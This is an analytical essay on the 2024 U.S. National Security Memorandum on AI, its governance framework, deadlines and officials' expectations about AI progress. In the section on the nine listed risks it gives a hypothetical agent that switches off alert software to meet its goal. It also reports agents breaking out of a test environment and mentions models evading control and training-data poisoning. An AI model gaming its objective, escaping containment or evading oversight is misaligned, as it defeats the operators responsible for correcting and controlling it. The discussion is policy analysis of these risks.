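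The Energy Department also had 180 days to launch a pilot project on "federated" AI, which combines computers or data at separate sites. The project was to cover training and running frontier-scale models. Federated AI could help if no single site had enough chips or electricity, or if an agency could not move its data. *Cybersecurity Implications of the First-Ever U.S. National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank, presented the project as a way to improve cyber operations, but the order mentions only performance and efficiency.

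For the private sector, Biden told the White House chief of staff's office to coordinate faster permits for data centres, power plants and transmission lines, but set no deadline. CSIS read the word "coordinate" as an admission that Congress and state and local governments held much of the necessary authority. It took the choice of the chief of staff's office, rather than the Energy Department alone, as a sign that the work was a political priority.

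Under Section 4.1, the Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence were to issue guidance that would let several agencies develop, buy and share the same general-purpose AI systems. The stated aim was to gain "the generality and economies of scale offered by frontier AI models".

It was still uncertain whether one model could serve so many users. Sam Bresnick of CSET said frontier models had possible uses in military decisions and logistics, but that these had "largely yet to be proven". The memorandum was preparing agencies to buy and share frontier AI based on what it was expected to do. Bresnick added that the memorandum did not cover the smaller models that run on drones and other hardware, though these models had many uses.

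One order in section 3.3 was based on an ability that AI already had. It told the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to consider how AI might affect their decisions about declassifying documents and anonymising data. The stated reason was that AI systems had "demonstrated the capacity to extract previously inaccessible insight" from redacted and anonymised material. An agency cannot take back a published document, so its redactions have to withstand later models as well as present ones. Although the order doesn't say so, this gives officials a reason to care about AI progress many years ahead.

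### Model weights, spies and visas

The security orders in section 3.2 assume that American AI is worth stealing. Within 90 days, National Security Council staff and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence were to review the government's intelligence priorities to help spy agencies better spot foreign threats to AI companies and chip makers. Within 180 days, officials were to identify the critical points in the AI supply chain and list the most likely ways foreign actors could disrupt or compromise them.

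Much of the value at risk lies in a model's weights, which cost a great deal to produce and almost nothing to copy. Companies had promised in July 2023 to guard the weights of unreleased models, and Executive Order 14110 then required developers of the largest models to report how they protected theirs. CSIS argued for government help on the grounds that there was little point in Americans spending tens or hundreds of billions of dollars on frontier models if China could steal them cheaply. That argument holds even if AI never becomes more than a valuable commercial product, so we can infer little from the orders about how capable the drafters thought AI would become.

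The orders on immigration assumed that AI progress would still depend on scarce human talent. The national security adviser had 90 days to convene agencies to explore faster visa processing for applicants working with sensitive technologies. One option was to narrow the criteria for a "secure advisory opinion", which McKenzie (2024), in *Biden Sets Priorities for Applications of AI to National Security*, describes as a multi-agency vetting procedure that can slow approval. The president's economic advisers had 180 days to analyse the AI talent market in the United States and abroad.

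The orders to recruit researchers are slightly at odds with the test for automated AI development. If the government had been sure that AI would do its own research by 2027, it would have had less reason to recruit researchers for the long term, although those who came quickly could still have helped the country automate AI research first. Doing both makes sense if officials were unsure how fast AI would progress.

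### The deadlines

The table counts calendar days from the signing. *President Biden Signs First National Security Memorandum Focused on AI*, by the law firm Alston & Bird, does the same for the 180-day tasks.

| Time allowed | Date | Main tasks due |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 23 November 2024 | Working group on buying AI for defence and intelligence |
| 90 days | 22 January 2025 | Review of intelligence priorities; meeting on visas for specialists |
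| 120 days | 21 February 2025 | Capability for classified cyber tests (NSA) and for nuclear tests (Energy Department) |
| 180 days | 22 April 2025 | Testing of at least two frontier models; guidance for developers; benchmarks; first nuclear evaluation; list of supply-chain risks |
| 210 days | 22 May 2025 | Plan for classified biological and chemical tests |
| 270 days | 21 July 2025 | First reports on test results; agencies' first progress reports to the president; pilot project for biological and chemical tests |
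| 540 days | 17 April 2026 | Guidance on biological and chemical research done by computer |
| Every year | At least five years after the first reports, to mid-2030 | Agencies' progress reports to the president |

Biden's term ended on 20 January 2025, 88 days after he signed the memorandum. Only two of the deadlines counted from the signing fell before he left: the 30-day deadline and a 45-day deadline for a coordination group of agencies' chief AI officers. McKenzie pointed this out the day after the signing. Biden was not standing for re-election, so the drafters knew that another president's officials would do most of the work.

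Most of the deadlines fall within nine months, but even a few months could matter at the pace of 2024. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as in the worked example above, it roughly triples in 180 days and grows about thirtyfold in 540. Officials who took the full 540 days to write the guidance on biological research would have been writing for a very different generation of models from the one they had in mind at the start.

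### Administrative habit and belief about AI

The length of a deadline is poor evidence of what the drafters believed about AI. Executive Order 14110 also set deadlines of 90, 120, 150, 180, 240 and 270 days for very different tasks. The Treasury had 150 days to report on how financial institutions should manage the cybersecurity risks of AI, and the Commerce Department had 240 days to report on ways of labelling AI-made content. According to the Congressional Research Service, the order on frontier AI that Trump signed in June 2026 set a 60-day deadline for a scheme to hire cybersecurity specialists. White House staff under both presidents evidently preferred deadlines in multiples of 30 days. NSM-25 gives 180 days both for testing frontier models and for studying the labour market, but the shared deadline doesn't show that the two were equally urgent.

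The yearly reports are only slightly more informative. They show that the memorandum expected AI to need the president's attention until at least 2030. Officials who foresaw AGI in 2027 might still have asked for the reports, because a reporting requirement takes little effort to write and a later president can cancel it.

Orders tied to events are better evidence of what the memorandum assumed about AI than orders tied to calendar dates. The Energy Department had 30 days for a nuclear evaluation, starting when it received a model. Agencies had 30 days after finishing a safety test to send the results to the AI Safety Institute. Both rules imply that models would keep arriving and that old results would soon lose their value. They are consistent with a belief that AI would improve steadily over the next few years, and neither depends on AI matching people at most tasks by a particular date.

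One order applied only if the institute or another agency found that a model could be used to harm public safety significantly. The institute was then to tell the developer and pass on any recommendations for reducing the risk. The order did not let the government stop the model's release. Officials who thought such a model was likely within months might have wanted stronger powers, but a memorandum to government agencies could not impose new duties on companies.

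The memorandum also could not fund the institute. Colin Shea-Blymyer of CSET counted eight tasks due in the following year for which the institute was wholly or partly responsible, and warned that it lacked significant funding and staff. The memorandum had made this small office the government's main source of warning about what new models could do, but the office needed Congress to pay the staff who would test them.

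## What did the governance framework assume about AI systems?

NSM-25 ordered safety tests for models that companies were about to release to the public. The Framework covers how the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and others may use AI once they have it. To write its rules, officials had to imagine someone using an AI system at work, and the rules fit some kinds of system better than others.

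### How the rules work

The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* covers AI that forms part of a national security system, including AI that agencies already had. Under it, agencies may not use AI with the intent or purpose to:

- profile, target or track people solely because they exercised legally protected rights
- unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer
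- unlawfully disadvantage people because of ethnicity, sex, religion or similar characteristics
- detect a person's emotional state without a lawful and justified reason
- infer a person's religion, race, politics or similar traits from biometric data alone
- estimate casualties and collateral damage before an attack without rigorous testing and trained people in charge of the estimates
- make the final decision on a person's immigration status
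- issue intelligence reports based solely on AI output without a sufficient warning to readers
- remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons

*Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) points out that no official can waive these bans. Several of them are narrow, however. In expert reactions published by Just Security, Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, objected to the word "solely". An agency that wants to watch a protester can usually cite some reason besides the protest.

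A use is *high-impact* if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to security, rights or safety. The Framework presumes this for a list of activities, such as classifying someone as a suspected terrorist or tracking people in real time by biometrics alone for military or police action. From April 2025, an agency had to take several steps before using AI in this way:

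- write down the system's purpose, expected benefit and possible failures, and show that AI suits the task better than the alternatives
- test it in realistic conditions and, where practicable, have someone outside the development team evaluate it
- train the operators in its limits and make named people accountable for its decisions
- keep monitoring it, and not use it at all if the benefits do not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks

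AI that affects federal employees, for instance in hiring or dismissal, needs these safeguards and a few more.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of the safeguards for a particular application for up to a year, and can renew the waiver. The officer must state in writing that the safeguard would increase risks to privacy, liberties or safety, unacceptably impede critical operations, or do exceptionally grave damage to national security. The agency must tell the president's national security adviser about each waiver within three days and send the adviser a yearly inventory of every high-impact use. Agencies must also set training requirements for people who build, operate or supervise AI systems or read their output.

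### A tool with a purpose and an operator

None of these rules depends on how capable a system is. The Framework has no compute threshold like the one in Executive Order 14110, and no benchmark score. An old face-matching program and the newest language model are subject to the same safeguards if both help decide who goes on a watchlist, while a frontier model might not be covered if an agency used it only to summarise newspapers. This makes sense for the harms the drafters had in mind, because wrongly placing a traveller on a watchlist does the same harm whether the software is simple or advanced. It also keeps the rules from going out of date each time models improve.

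The safeguards assume that somebody can state what the system is for, that its operator can learn how it is likely to fail, and that an official is accountable for the result. These assumptions hold well for a program that finds vehicles in satellite photographs but less well for a general-purpose model, even though the memorandum expected shared, multi-purpose systems to replace many single-purpose tools. If hundreds of analysts use one model for translation, coding and research, the agency has to assess each high-impact use separately and notice whenever a new one begins.

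AI agents, which choose and carry out a series of steps on their own, are harder still to oversee, because an official can approve an agent's task without knowing which steps it will take. The Framework's requirements for monitoring and for reporting "anomalous" uses would help, but most of its safeguards apply before the agent starts work.

### Clauses that look further ahead

The nuclear clause applies to "informing" the president's decision as well as executing it, so it covers at least some warning and analysis. AI can still be used in this work as long as a human is in the loop, but the clause doesn't define how much that human has to do, and an officer with two minutes to check a machine's warning might just approve it. The clause is poor evidence of what the drafters expected from AI. If the aim is to keep the decision with the president, the same rule would be reasonable for 1980s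 software or for a system that outperformed every general. Liang treats the clause as a restatement of existing policy, and notes that Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping renewed their commitment to the same principle three weeks after the signing.

The framework also classes the use of malicious software as high-impact if the software is designed to let AI, "automatically and without human oversight", spread autonomously, damage critical infrastructure, or write or rewrite code in ways that risk unintended operation. Because the framework restricts this use rather than prohibiting it, it evidently assumes that an American agency might want such a weapon. It also assumes that code written by AI might do something its operators had not planned. The safeguards are hard to apply here because they require "appropriate" human oversight of software designed to work without any. In practice,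 the oversight would have to come before launch, when officials decide where to release the software and how to stop it.

Two clauses deal with intelligence analysis produced by AI alone. One bans such reports unless they carry a warning, and the other classifies a use as high-impact if AI is the "sole means" of producing finished analysis. Together they allow an agency to publish a report that no analyst wrote, as long as it labels the report and follows the safeguards for high-impact uses.

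The October 2024 framework included a rule for AI-generated intelligence products, and agencies later produced them. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, labelled its AI products "machine-generated", and its director told a conference that "no human hands" took part in issuing them, according to Breaking Defense. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director said that his agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes the report as written without human involvement.

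A label shows where a report came from, but not whether it is right. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, warns that analysts may give AI assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative, and that models produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses. The warning rule also depends on the word "solely", so an analyst who lightly edits a machine's draft could argue that the rule no longer applies, even though the draft's errors may remain.

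### The nine listed risks

Section 4.2(c) of the memorandum directs the heads of agencies to monitor, assess and mitigate the risks of their own use of AI. The White House text lists nine such risks.

| Risk | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Physical safety | Unintended danger to life or property |
| Privacy | Harm, embarrassment or unfairness to individuals |
| Discrimination and bias | Inappropriate surveillance or profiling, among other harms |
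| Inappropriate use | Operators do not fully understand what a system can and cannot do |
| Lack of transparency | Agencies document their AI poorly, or secrecy keeps the public uninformed |
| Lack of accountability | Staff rely on AI too much, or misuse it without consequences |
| Data spillage | A system reveals its training data, or classified data reaches the wrong network |
| Poor performance | An agency trains a system badly, uses it for the wrong task or fits it badly into people's work |
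| Deliberate manipulation | Foreign states or others undermine a system's accuracy or extract secrets from it |

AI researchers also worry about a system that pursues aims its operators did not give it. Suppose an agency tells an AI agent to reduce the number of security alerts on a network, and the agent switches off the software that raises them. No foreign state has manipulated it. The agent's performance is excellent by the measure the agency chose, so "poor performance" fits only if we count a badly chosen goal as bad training. "Inappropriate use" places the fault in the operators' understanding of the system. "Physical safety" covers any cause, but only if someone is hurt or property is damaged.

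None of the nine listed risks therefore mentions this danger, though several might cover its consequences. The Framework tells agencies to look for risks beyond those listed that are specific to each use. An official who already had this danger in mind could add it, but nothing in the list would prompt anyone to do so. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, newspapers were by September 2026 covering a real case in which hundreds of OpenAI agents had broken out of a test environment.

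Section 7 of the memorandum is broader, defining "AI safety" as minimising harm from "malicious use, misapplication, failures, accidents, and unintended behavior of AI models". "Unintended behavior" would include the agent that switched off the alerts, along with any ordinary software fault. But the memorandum uses the term "AI safety" only in section 3, which covers developers' models and research, and not in section 4, which governs the agencies' own use of AI.

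The drafters clearly knew that a model might evade human control. Executive Order 14110 had listed this among the abilities of a dangerous model, and the AI Safety Institute was to test whether models could act maliciously on their own. Section 3.3 of the memorandum told agencies to prioritize safety research, which could include *interpretability*, the study of how a model works internally. The drafters seem to have regarded the danger as a problem for testers and scientists studying new models, and not yet as one that an office using AI would have to manage.

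### Updating as an answer to uncertainty

Section 4.2 cites "the rapid rate of ongoing technological change" and requires rules that can adapt to it. The main way to adapt them is for the National Security Council's Deputies Committee, made up of the second-ranking officials of the main security departments, to amend the Framework. Department heads must also review their own guidance every year, and the national security adviser must bring agencies together at least once a year to make their rules more consistent. Department heads can add to the lists of prohibited and high-impact uses as needed, but the Framework gives them no power to remove uses from those lists.

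Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had worked on AI policy in Biden's White House, praised this arrangement in Just Security because it lets the rules change along with the technology. Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute also wanted continuous review, but to keep the restrictions from unduly limiting useful applications. Both could support the procedure because it doesn't determine whether the rules should become stricter or looser, which suits a government that expects change but doesn't know what kind.

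The memorandum has the Deputies Committee review the Framework "periodically", with no fixed interval. The weakness of this process is that no test result or level of capability obliges the committee to meet. By contrast, Anthropic's policy of the same month named a level of ability in AI research that would require stronger protections. The national security adviser was to receive the AI Safety Institute's findings on new models, the agencies' inventories and the notices of waivers, and so would have been well placed to see that the rules had fallen behind. But somebody in that office would have had to make the connection and act on it. In June 2026 the next administration issued NSPM-11, which has no comparable framework, according to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*.

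### The objection that existing systems were not good enough

Many critics in 2024 were more concerned about the AI systems agencies were already using than about what AI might become. AFP's *US unveils national security memorandum on AI* (2024) reports that more than a dozen civil society groups wrote to the administration that July, complaining that the public knew little about the AI in use at the FBI, the CIA and similar agencies. In the letter, which the Brennan Center (2024) published, the groups warned that without robust safeguards AI would "automate, expand, and make even more opaque" some of the government's most intrusive programmes.

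In the week of the signing, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) published a technical version of the objection in *Mind the Gap*, a paper from the AI Now Institute. They argued that the debate over whether AI might help someone build a nuclear or biological weapon had drawn attention away from its present use in surveillance and targeting. They described commercial general-purpose models as inaccurate and open to manipulation, for example by someone who plants false material in web pages used for training. Military engineers normally trace every component of a critical system to its source, but nobody can do that for a model trained on much of the internet with the help of unknown workers. They concluded that such models might be impossible to make secure enough for military deployment, and quoted the US Navy's chief information officer, who had said that commercial models were "not recommended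 for operational use cases".

Secrecy makes errors harder to find. Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former National Security Council lawyer, wrote in Just Security of a "double black box", meaning opaque algorithms used inside secret operations. Toomey objected that the new rules left agencies to police themselves and gave people no notice or redress when an AI system harmed them. The rules provide these protections only to the government's own employees, and not, for example, to travellers on a watchlist. Employees must be told when AI informed an adverse employment decision and, where practicable, be given a way to dispute it.

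On the White House press call of 23 October 2024, a Defense One reporter, prompted by the AI Now paper, asked about false positives and invented answers. An official pointed to pilots and experiments, and said that agencies must accredit every national security system as fit for its mission and that the government would continuously update the Framework as problems arose. A colleague added that the memorandum ordered classified testing "for this very reason", and that experiments would show which systems suited which missions.

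The Framework's approach suits routine work. An agency that wants AI to translate documents can run a pilot, have linguists check the results and drop the system if it makes too many mistakes, which is roughly what the Framework tells it to do. Pilots work much less well when an agency is looking for something rare. In an invented example, a system screens a million travellers, of whom 100 are real threats. It catches 99% of the threats and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, so it flags 99 real threats and 9,999 innocent people, and only about one flag in a hundred is correct. A pilot with 1,000 travellers would probably include no real threats, so it could not show whether the system catches them. Watchlists and targeting, the uses that worried the critics most, also involve looking for rare cases.

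Accreditation offers limited assurance. According to GovCIO Media's *NGA Goes Big on Data Labeling Amid AI Development*, the geospatial agency's scheme for accrediting models on accuracy was a pilot. And if an agency cannot examine a model's training data, the Framework lets it rely on "sufficient descriptive information" from the supplier. This leaves the gap in traceability open, and better models would not close it, even though they would make fewer mistakes.

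The classified tests measure whether a model can help someone build a weapon, which does not show whether it will interpret an intercepted message correctly. Under section 3.3(d) of the memorandum, the agency that wants to use an AI system, not the AI Safety Institute, judges whether it is suitable for the government's own national security work.

On the call, the officials did not address the complaint about secrecy. The Framework requires that waiver totals be published yearly and that oversight reports be unclassified as far as possible. EPIC's *White House Publishes Memorandum and Framework for Governing the Use of AI* (2024) found few details of what any public reporting would contain, and no clear requirement for independent oversight. An agency whose pilot went badly would therefore have had to tell its own leaders, but not necessarily anyone outside the government.

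## What did the officials behind it say they expected?

Officials explained NSM-25 publicly on a call with reporters on the evening of 23 October 2024, and in a fact sheet and a speech by Jake Sullivan the next day. Sullivan has said more since leaving office, as have two others behind the memorandum: Ben Buchanan, who was Biden's special adviser on AI, and Teddy (Tantum) Collins, who worked at DeepMind for five years before joining the White House and helping to write it. The later accounts are franker, but the October ones are better evidence of what officials expected at the time, because they did not yet know how the next models would turn out.

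### The premises they gave in October 2024

According to the White House fact sheet, the memorandum's "fundamental premise" was that advances at the frontier of AI would have significant implications for national security and foreign policy "in the near future". Section 1 of the memorandum has no equivalent sentence. It says that AI is likely to affect almost every area of national security, without saying when.

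The premise is still modest. "Near future" could mean one year or five, and a model that helped hackers find software flaws somewhat faster would have "significant implications" even if it didn't come close to human ability at most tasks.

White House staff also argued in the fact sheet that AI was "moving too fast", and was too complex, for the country to rely only on a few large firms. The memorandum therefore backed the National AI Research Resource, a programme to let universities, civil society groups and small businesses do serious AI research.

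On the White House press call, an official said the administration's whole approach to AI rested on a premise that frontier AI, meaning the capabilities that had come from transformers and large language models, was "poised to shape geopolitical, military, and intelligence competition". The official was more specific than the fact sheet about which technology mattered. "Poised" also implies that most of the effects were still to come, though the official gave no date.

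The other official on the call said agencies had to adopt the technology quickly because rivals such as China might otherwise achieve a "strategic surprise". This official called cybersecurity, counter-intelligence and military logistics very clear uses. None of these requires AI that matches people at most tasks, and a rival could also achieve a surprise by making better use of ordinary models.

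No reporter asked either official how fast AI would advance. The four who got a turn asked about autonomous weapons, companies' voluntary commitments, errors in commercial models, and export controls.

### Sullivan's speech at the National Defense University

Sullivan gave the fullest explanation to an audience of rising military and intelligence leaders. He told them that three things set AI apart from earlier leaps such as electrification, nuclear weapons, space flight and the internet: the speed of its development, uncertainty about its growth, and the leading role of private companies.

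His example of speed was research on protein folding, which matters for medicine because a protein's shape affects how it interacts with other molecules. By 2018, he said, people had worked out the structures of about 150,000 proteins, some after years of laboratory work. By 2022 Google DeepMind had published predictions for nearly all known proteins, hundreds of millions in total and more than a thousand times the 2018 number. He asked the audience to imagine the same pace of change in nuclear physics, rocketry or stealth.

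The comparison is not exact, because it sets laboratory findings against a program's predictions. It also falls outside the memorandum's main subject, since DeepMind's system did one job and NSM-25 defines frontier models as general-purpose. The example shows how suddenly AI can change a field of science, but it is little evidence of how quickly large language models were improving.

Sullivan also said that a particular AI application in intelligence, military or commercial work could look "fundamentally different six weeks from now". He was probably trying to stop the audience from treating AI as an ordinary purchase. If he meant it literally, most of the memorandum's deadlines were too slow, since agencies had 120 days or more for nearly all the testing work.

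On AI's future growth he was much less sure. Over four years he had asked scientists, company heads, engineers and civil society advocates what to expect next, and they disagreed. He described the two ends of the range:

- **Rapid growth.** AI's capabilities would continue to grow exponentially, "building on themselves", and this could happen "well within this decade". The world might then be close to one of the most significant technological shifts in human history.
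- **A plateau.** Progress had stopped or soon would, or would at least slow considerably. Dramatic breakthroughs were further off, and what mattered most for the foreseeable future was putting existing capabilities to use.

He added that people at the second end of the range still thought AI would be consequential. The first end is close to a description of transformative AI, although he did not use that term in this passage or mention AGI anywhere in the speech.

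Sullivan did not say which view he found more likely. He called the degree of uncertainty "unprecedented" and said his job was to make sure the government was ready for every scenario, wherever AI was headed "in 2025, 2027, 2030, and beyond". He did not predict how advanced AI would be in any of those years.

Faster adoption makes sense whether AI stalls or advances quickly. If it stalls, the country that makes the best use of existing systems gains the advantage, and if it advances quickly, agencies that already know how to buy, test and run it will adapt sooner. Sullivan spoke most urgently about adoption, saying that America could have "the best team" and still lose by not putting it on the field.

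Sullivan said the leading role of companies made planning even harder. Public money had funded many of the major technological advances of the previous 80 years, but private companies had driven much of the past decade's progress in AI. But he was glad that taxpayers did not have to pay the full cost of training models, which he said could be "staggeringly high".

### Electricity, and what he would not predict

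Sullivan was most definite about infrastructure. He said it was "for certain" that the United States would risk falling behind unless it rapidly built more of it, adding "tens or even hundreds of gigawatts" of clean power to the grid in the next few years.

Buchanan and Collins (2025), in *The AI Grand Bargain*, cited an estimate by Anthropic that American AI would need 50 gigawatts of new power by 2028, roughly what Argentina uses. (Buchanan discloses in the essay that he advises Anthropic.) They also wrote that the United States added almost no net new power between 2005 and 2020, but more than 100 gigawatts after Biden took office in 2021. The upper part of Sullivan's range would therefore have meant adding power faster than the country had in decades.

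His certainty about the grid is compatible with his neutrality about AI's growth, though the two are in some tension. Someone who thought a plateau was as likely as not would be less certain that the grid needed hundreds of gigawatts. But demand for electricity could keep rising after models stopped improving, as more people and companies used them. His range also ran from tens to hundreds of gigawatts, so he was more certain that the grid needed more power than he was about how much.

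Later in the speech, Sullivan sorted the changes from AI by how well officials could foresee them. He said AI was already reshaping logistics, software flaw detection and intelligence analysis. Applications that would change how the military trains and fights were "looming on the horizon". He said officials "truly cannot predict" the form or speed of other changes, and compared this with the early Cold War, when planners could not really have imagined today's cyber operations. His reason for updating the Framework regularly was likewise that new capabilities and legal questions might still emerge.

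He did confidently predict that safeguards would make agencies adopt AI faster, because officials who doubt that a system is safe are slower to try it. He cited the railways as a precedent, where safety standards had let trains run faster. An official on the White House call similarly said that agencies experiment less when they do not know what the rules allow.

Buchanan later said that White House staff had studied the railway example closely and discussed it with Biden. He said early accidents had put people off trains, and that signalling, air brakes and standard track widths had helped win them back. The argument works if doubts about safety or legality are holding agencies back, but less well if the obstacles are old computers, slow purchasing or a shortage of skilled staff, which clear rules do not fix.

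### Where the explanations went further than the text

The table compares the October explanations with the signed memorandum.

| Subject | Signed memorandum | Officials' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| When AI will matter | No date or period | "In the near future" (White House fact sheet) |
| Effect on national security | AI "could transform the national security mission" | Some applications "will transform" how the military trains and fights (Sullivan) |
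| Speed | "The AI frontier is moving quickly" | Faster than other technologies, with fundamental change possible in six weeks (Sullivan) |
| Future capability | AI "may continue to become more powerful and general-purpose" | Anything from exponential growth within the decade to a plateau (Sullivan) |
| Electricity | Faster permits, with no quantity or deadline | Tens or even hundreds of gigawatts in a few years (Sullivan) |

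Officials were more definite than the memorandum about how soon AI would matter, how quickly it was changing and how much power it would need, but the memorandum was slightly bolder about how capable AI would become. It states that the drivers of progress "show little sign of abating", which counts against an early plateau, while Sullivan spent about as much time discussing a plateau as the alternative.

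The speech and the memorandum differ partly because they had different purposes. Sullivan wanted his listeners to adopt AI quickly, and vivid language helps with that, but it is less useful in a written instruction to 26 officials. The difference over electricity is substantive, because with a figure in gigawatts, agencies would have known how large a building programme the White House had in mind.

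### Buchanan and the claim that the government knew

Buchanan's best-known account of what he expected is his interview on The Ezra Klein Show, *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025), published on 4 March, six weeks after Biden left office. Its title makes a stronger claim about timing than anything Buchanan said in it.

Klein made the boldest forecast. He said people from AI companies and government had told him, one after another, that AGI was two to three years away and would arrive during Trump's second term, and he thought they were right. These people had previously expected it to take five to fifteen years.

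Buchanan was more careful. He disliked the term AGI, but he expected "extraordinarily capable AI systems" that it would fit in the next couple of years, quite likely during Trump's presidency. When Klein asked what he meant, Buchanan gave the usual definition of AGI and said he did not know whether the world would "quite see that in the next four years or so". He still expected something like it, with systems of remarkable breadth that would exceed human ability in some cases. When Klein spoke of systems that could replace people in demanding jobs, Buchanan agreed but added "or key parts" of those jobs.

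He was therefore predicting something close to AGI by about early 2029, though he was unsure whether it would meet the full definition. That prediction is much stronger than the memorandum's "may continue to become more powerful".

It is harder to say how much of this Buchanan believed in October 2024, because later events could have made an earlier hunch seem more certain in hindsight. By the time of the interview, OpenAI had released Deep Research, a tool that writes research reports, and the full version of o1, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had released its reasoning model R1. Klein said Deep Research had produced in minutes a report as good as the median of what his own teams could do in days. Buchanan, talking about AI and jobs, said the trend was clearer than it had been in 2023 and 2024.

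Some of his confidence came earlier. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, recorded in late 2025, he traced it to the years 2018 to 2020, when researchers worked out the scaling laws, and to OpenAI's release of GPT-3 in May 2020. That summer he published an article in *Foreign Affairs* arguing that the United States should pay less attention to data and more to computing power. He said that he and a few colleagues arrived at the White House in 2021 with this conviction but could not yet prove it. So he had long believed that more computing power would bring better models, but nothing he published in 2020 or said in these interviews shows that he expected AGI by a particular date when Biden signed the memorandum.

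Buchanan told The Ezra Klein Show that AI developers seldom lobbied him for particular policies. They told him that very powerful systems were coming "much sooner than you think" and that the government should get ready. The developers knew more about unreleased models than anyone in government did, but they also stood to gain if officials believed them, especially because they wanted help getting electricity.

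Buchanan said that the administration had been building a foundation for something "that was not going to arrive during our time in office". He was more specific about mass disruption of jobs, saying that officials had known it would not be a question for 2023 or 2024. At the least, then, he was not expecting AGI within months of the signing.

Klein thought the policy response was thin, and asked why almost everything the government had done was voluntary if the most transformative technology in history was two or three years away. Buchanan replied that a person could conclude from the trend that such a technology was coming fairly soon and still not have a detailed plan for 2027 or 2028, because officials should understand what they are doing before they act. That is a reasonable defence of caution. It also means that officials who issued mild orders may still have expected very powerful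 AI soon.

### What Buchanan said the memorandum was for

When Buchanan talked about the memorandum itself, he mostly described its practical purposes. One was to tell AI companies that the government wanted to help protect their secrets from spies. He was worried about hacking and about researchers who discussed valuable techniques at parties in San Francisco. He said there had been little time to build on that offer because Biden signed the document so late.

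AI was also meant to help analysts cope with the volume of intelligence. The United States collects far more satellite images than people can examine, and AI could pick out the important ones for human review. Better models would improve the results, but the plan would have made sense even with the models of 2024.

Buchanan told ChinaTalk in late 2025 that the drafters included the line about a "paradigm shift" within AI because defence and intelligence officials often said they had been using AI for years and had funded AI research in the 1980s. The drafters wanted them to see that the new general-purpose models were different. He said the real test was how soon after a model's release an agency could put it to work, including on classified networks, and how far the agency would redesign its work around the model.

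Buchanan also discussed with the interviewer, Jordan Schneider, whether AI would force intelligence agencies to reorganise. He said that the administration had raised this question but made only the "very beginnings" of an answer, partly because "the tech wasn't there in '23 and '24". This suggests that the drafters did not think they already had transformative AI, and it is consistent with the emphasis on pilots and experiments in October 2024.

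Buchanan feared that America would invent AI and other countries would learn to fight with it. He compared this to the tank, which Britain and France invented in the First World War and Germany used to overrun much of Europe in the Second. He said a lead in computing power only gives the country time, and that it gets "zero points" if it fails to use that time. Sullivan had made the same argument in 2024 with his image of the unused team. The argument does not depend on AGI, since the tank was a powerful weapon but did not transform the whole economy.

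Buchanan said the administration's controls on chip exports to China were sound without any assumption about AGI, because the chips were also useful for work on nuclear weapons and codebreaking. He did not make the same claim for the memorandum. By then he was also advising Anthropic and other firms, as he disclosed in the later interview. In March, Klein had introduced him as someone no AI company was paying.

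### Collins and the agencies that thought too small

In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, which he co-hosted in July 2025, Collins said he had talked to many people in the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies while working on the memorandum. He said they typically agreed that AI would be a very big deal, then named a single well-defined process that it might speed up by 30% within 18 months.

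He called this "limited incrementalist thinking". He thought that if AI was going to matter as much as electricity or markets, aiming for a 30% improvement to one office's procedure missed the point. He had wanted officials to consider how deep and systematic the changes could be, but found they were often blind to "the long tail of really transformative possibilities".

The two sides could easily misunderstand each other. At the growth rate in the earlier worked example, effective compute would rise about thirtyfold in the same 18 months. That would not make an office thirty times as fast, and the officials may have been right about their own procedures. But someone who had spent five years at an AI laboratory would naturally focus on the thirtyfold rise, while a manager with a budget would focus on the 18 months.

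Collins was saying that agencies ignored the possibility of a transformation, not necessarily that he expected one, since "long tail" usually refers to outcomes that are each unlikely. His remarks are the clearest evidence from a drafter that people working on the memorandum had such outcomes in mind. They also suggest that little of this reached the text because the drafters needed the cooperation of agencies that were thinking about much smaller changes. Collins did not say this himself, and the published drafting history is too thin to confirm it.

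He did say that agencies were used to building one narrow system for each task. Because a general-purpose model needs enormous computing resources and can serve many offices, he said, they would have to pool their money and equipment. The memorandum's orders on shared systems make sense as an answer to that practical problem, whatever one expects of future models.

His guest, Richard Danzig, who had been secretary of the navy under President Clinton, worried instead that waiting for AGI gave officials an excuse to put off work they could do now. He expected AI to be "spiky", advancing quickly at some tasks and slowly at others, and saw cybersecurity as the field it was already changing. He thought the best way to prepare for an unpredictable future was to start building expertise and relationships with companies immediately.

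Collins largely agreed. He described the memorandum as the first of the "baby steps" the government needed, and said it remained very far short of where he and his colleagues wanted it to be. Much of his job had been explaining to policymakers what people in Silicon Valley meant, and the reverse, which suggests that even the basic vocabulary for discussing powerful AI was not yet common in government in 2024.

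### Sullivan after leaving office

Sullivan's later statements stay closest to what he said on the day of the signing. In the summer of 2025 Nathan Labenz, host of the AI podcast The Cognitive Revolution, asked him how "AGI-pilled" he was, meaning how convinced he was that AGI was coming soon. Sullivan answered, in the episode *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, that transformative AI in the next couple of years was a "distinct possibility". He said he had taken it very seriously as national security adviser and policy had to allow for it. But he did not regard it as inevitable, or as certain to arrive by 2027, 2028 or even 2030, because very smart people disagreed.

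This is a little more explicit than his speech, which did not use the words "transformative AI". In both, he describes a fast scenario that the government must be ready for, but refuses to assume it will happen. Because he had publicly described that scenario in October 2024, hindsight is less of a worry here than with Buchanan's dates.

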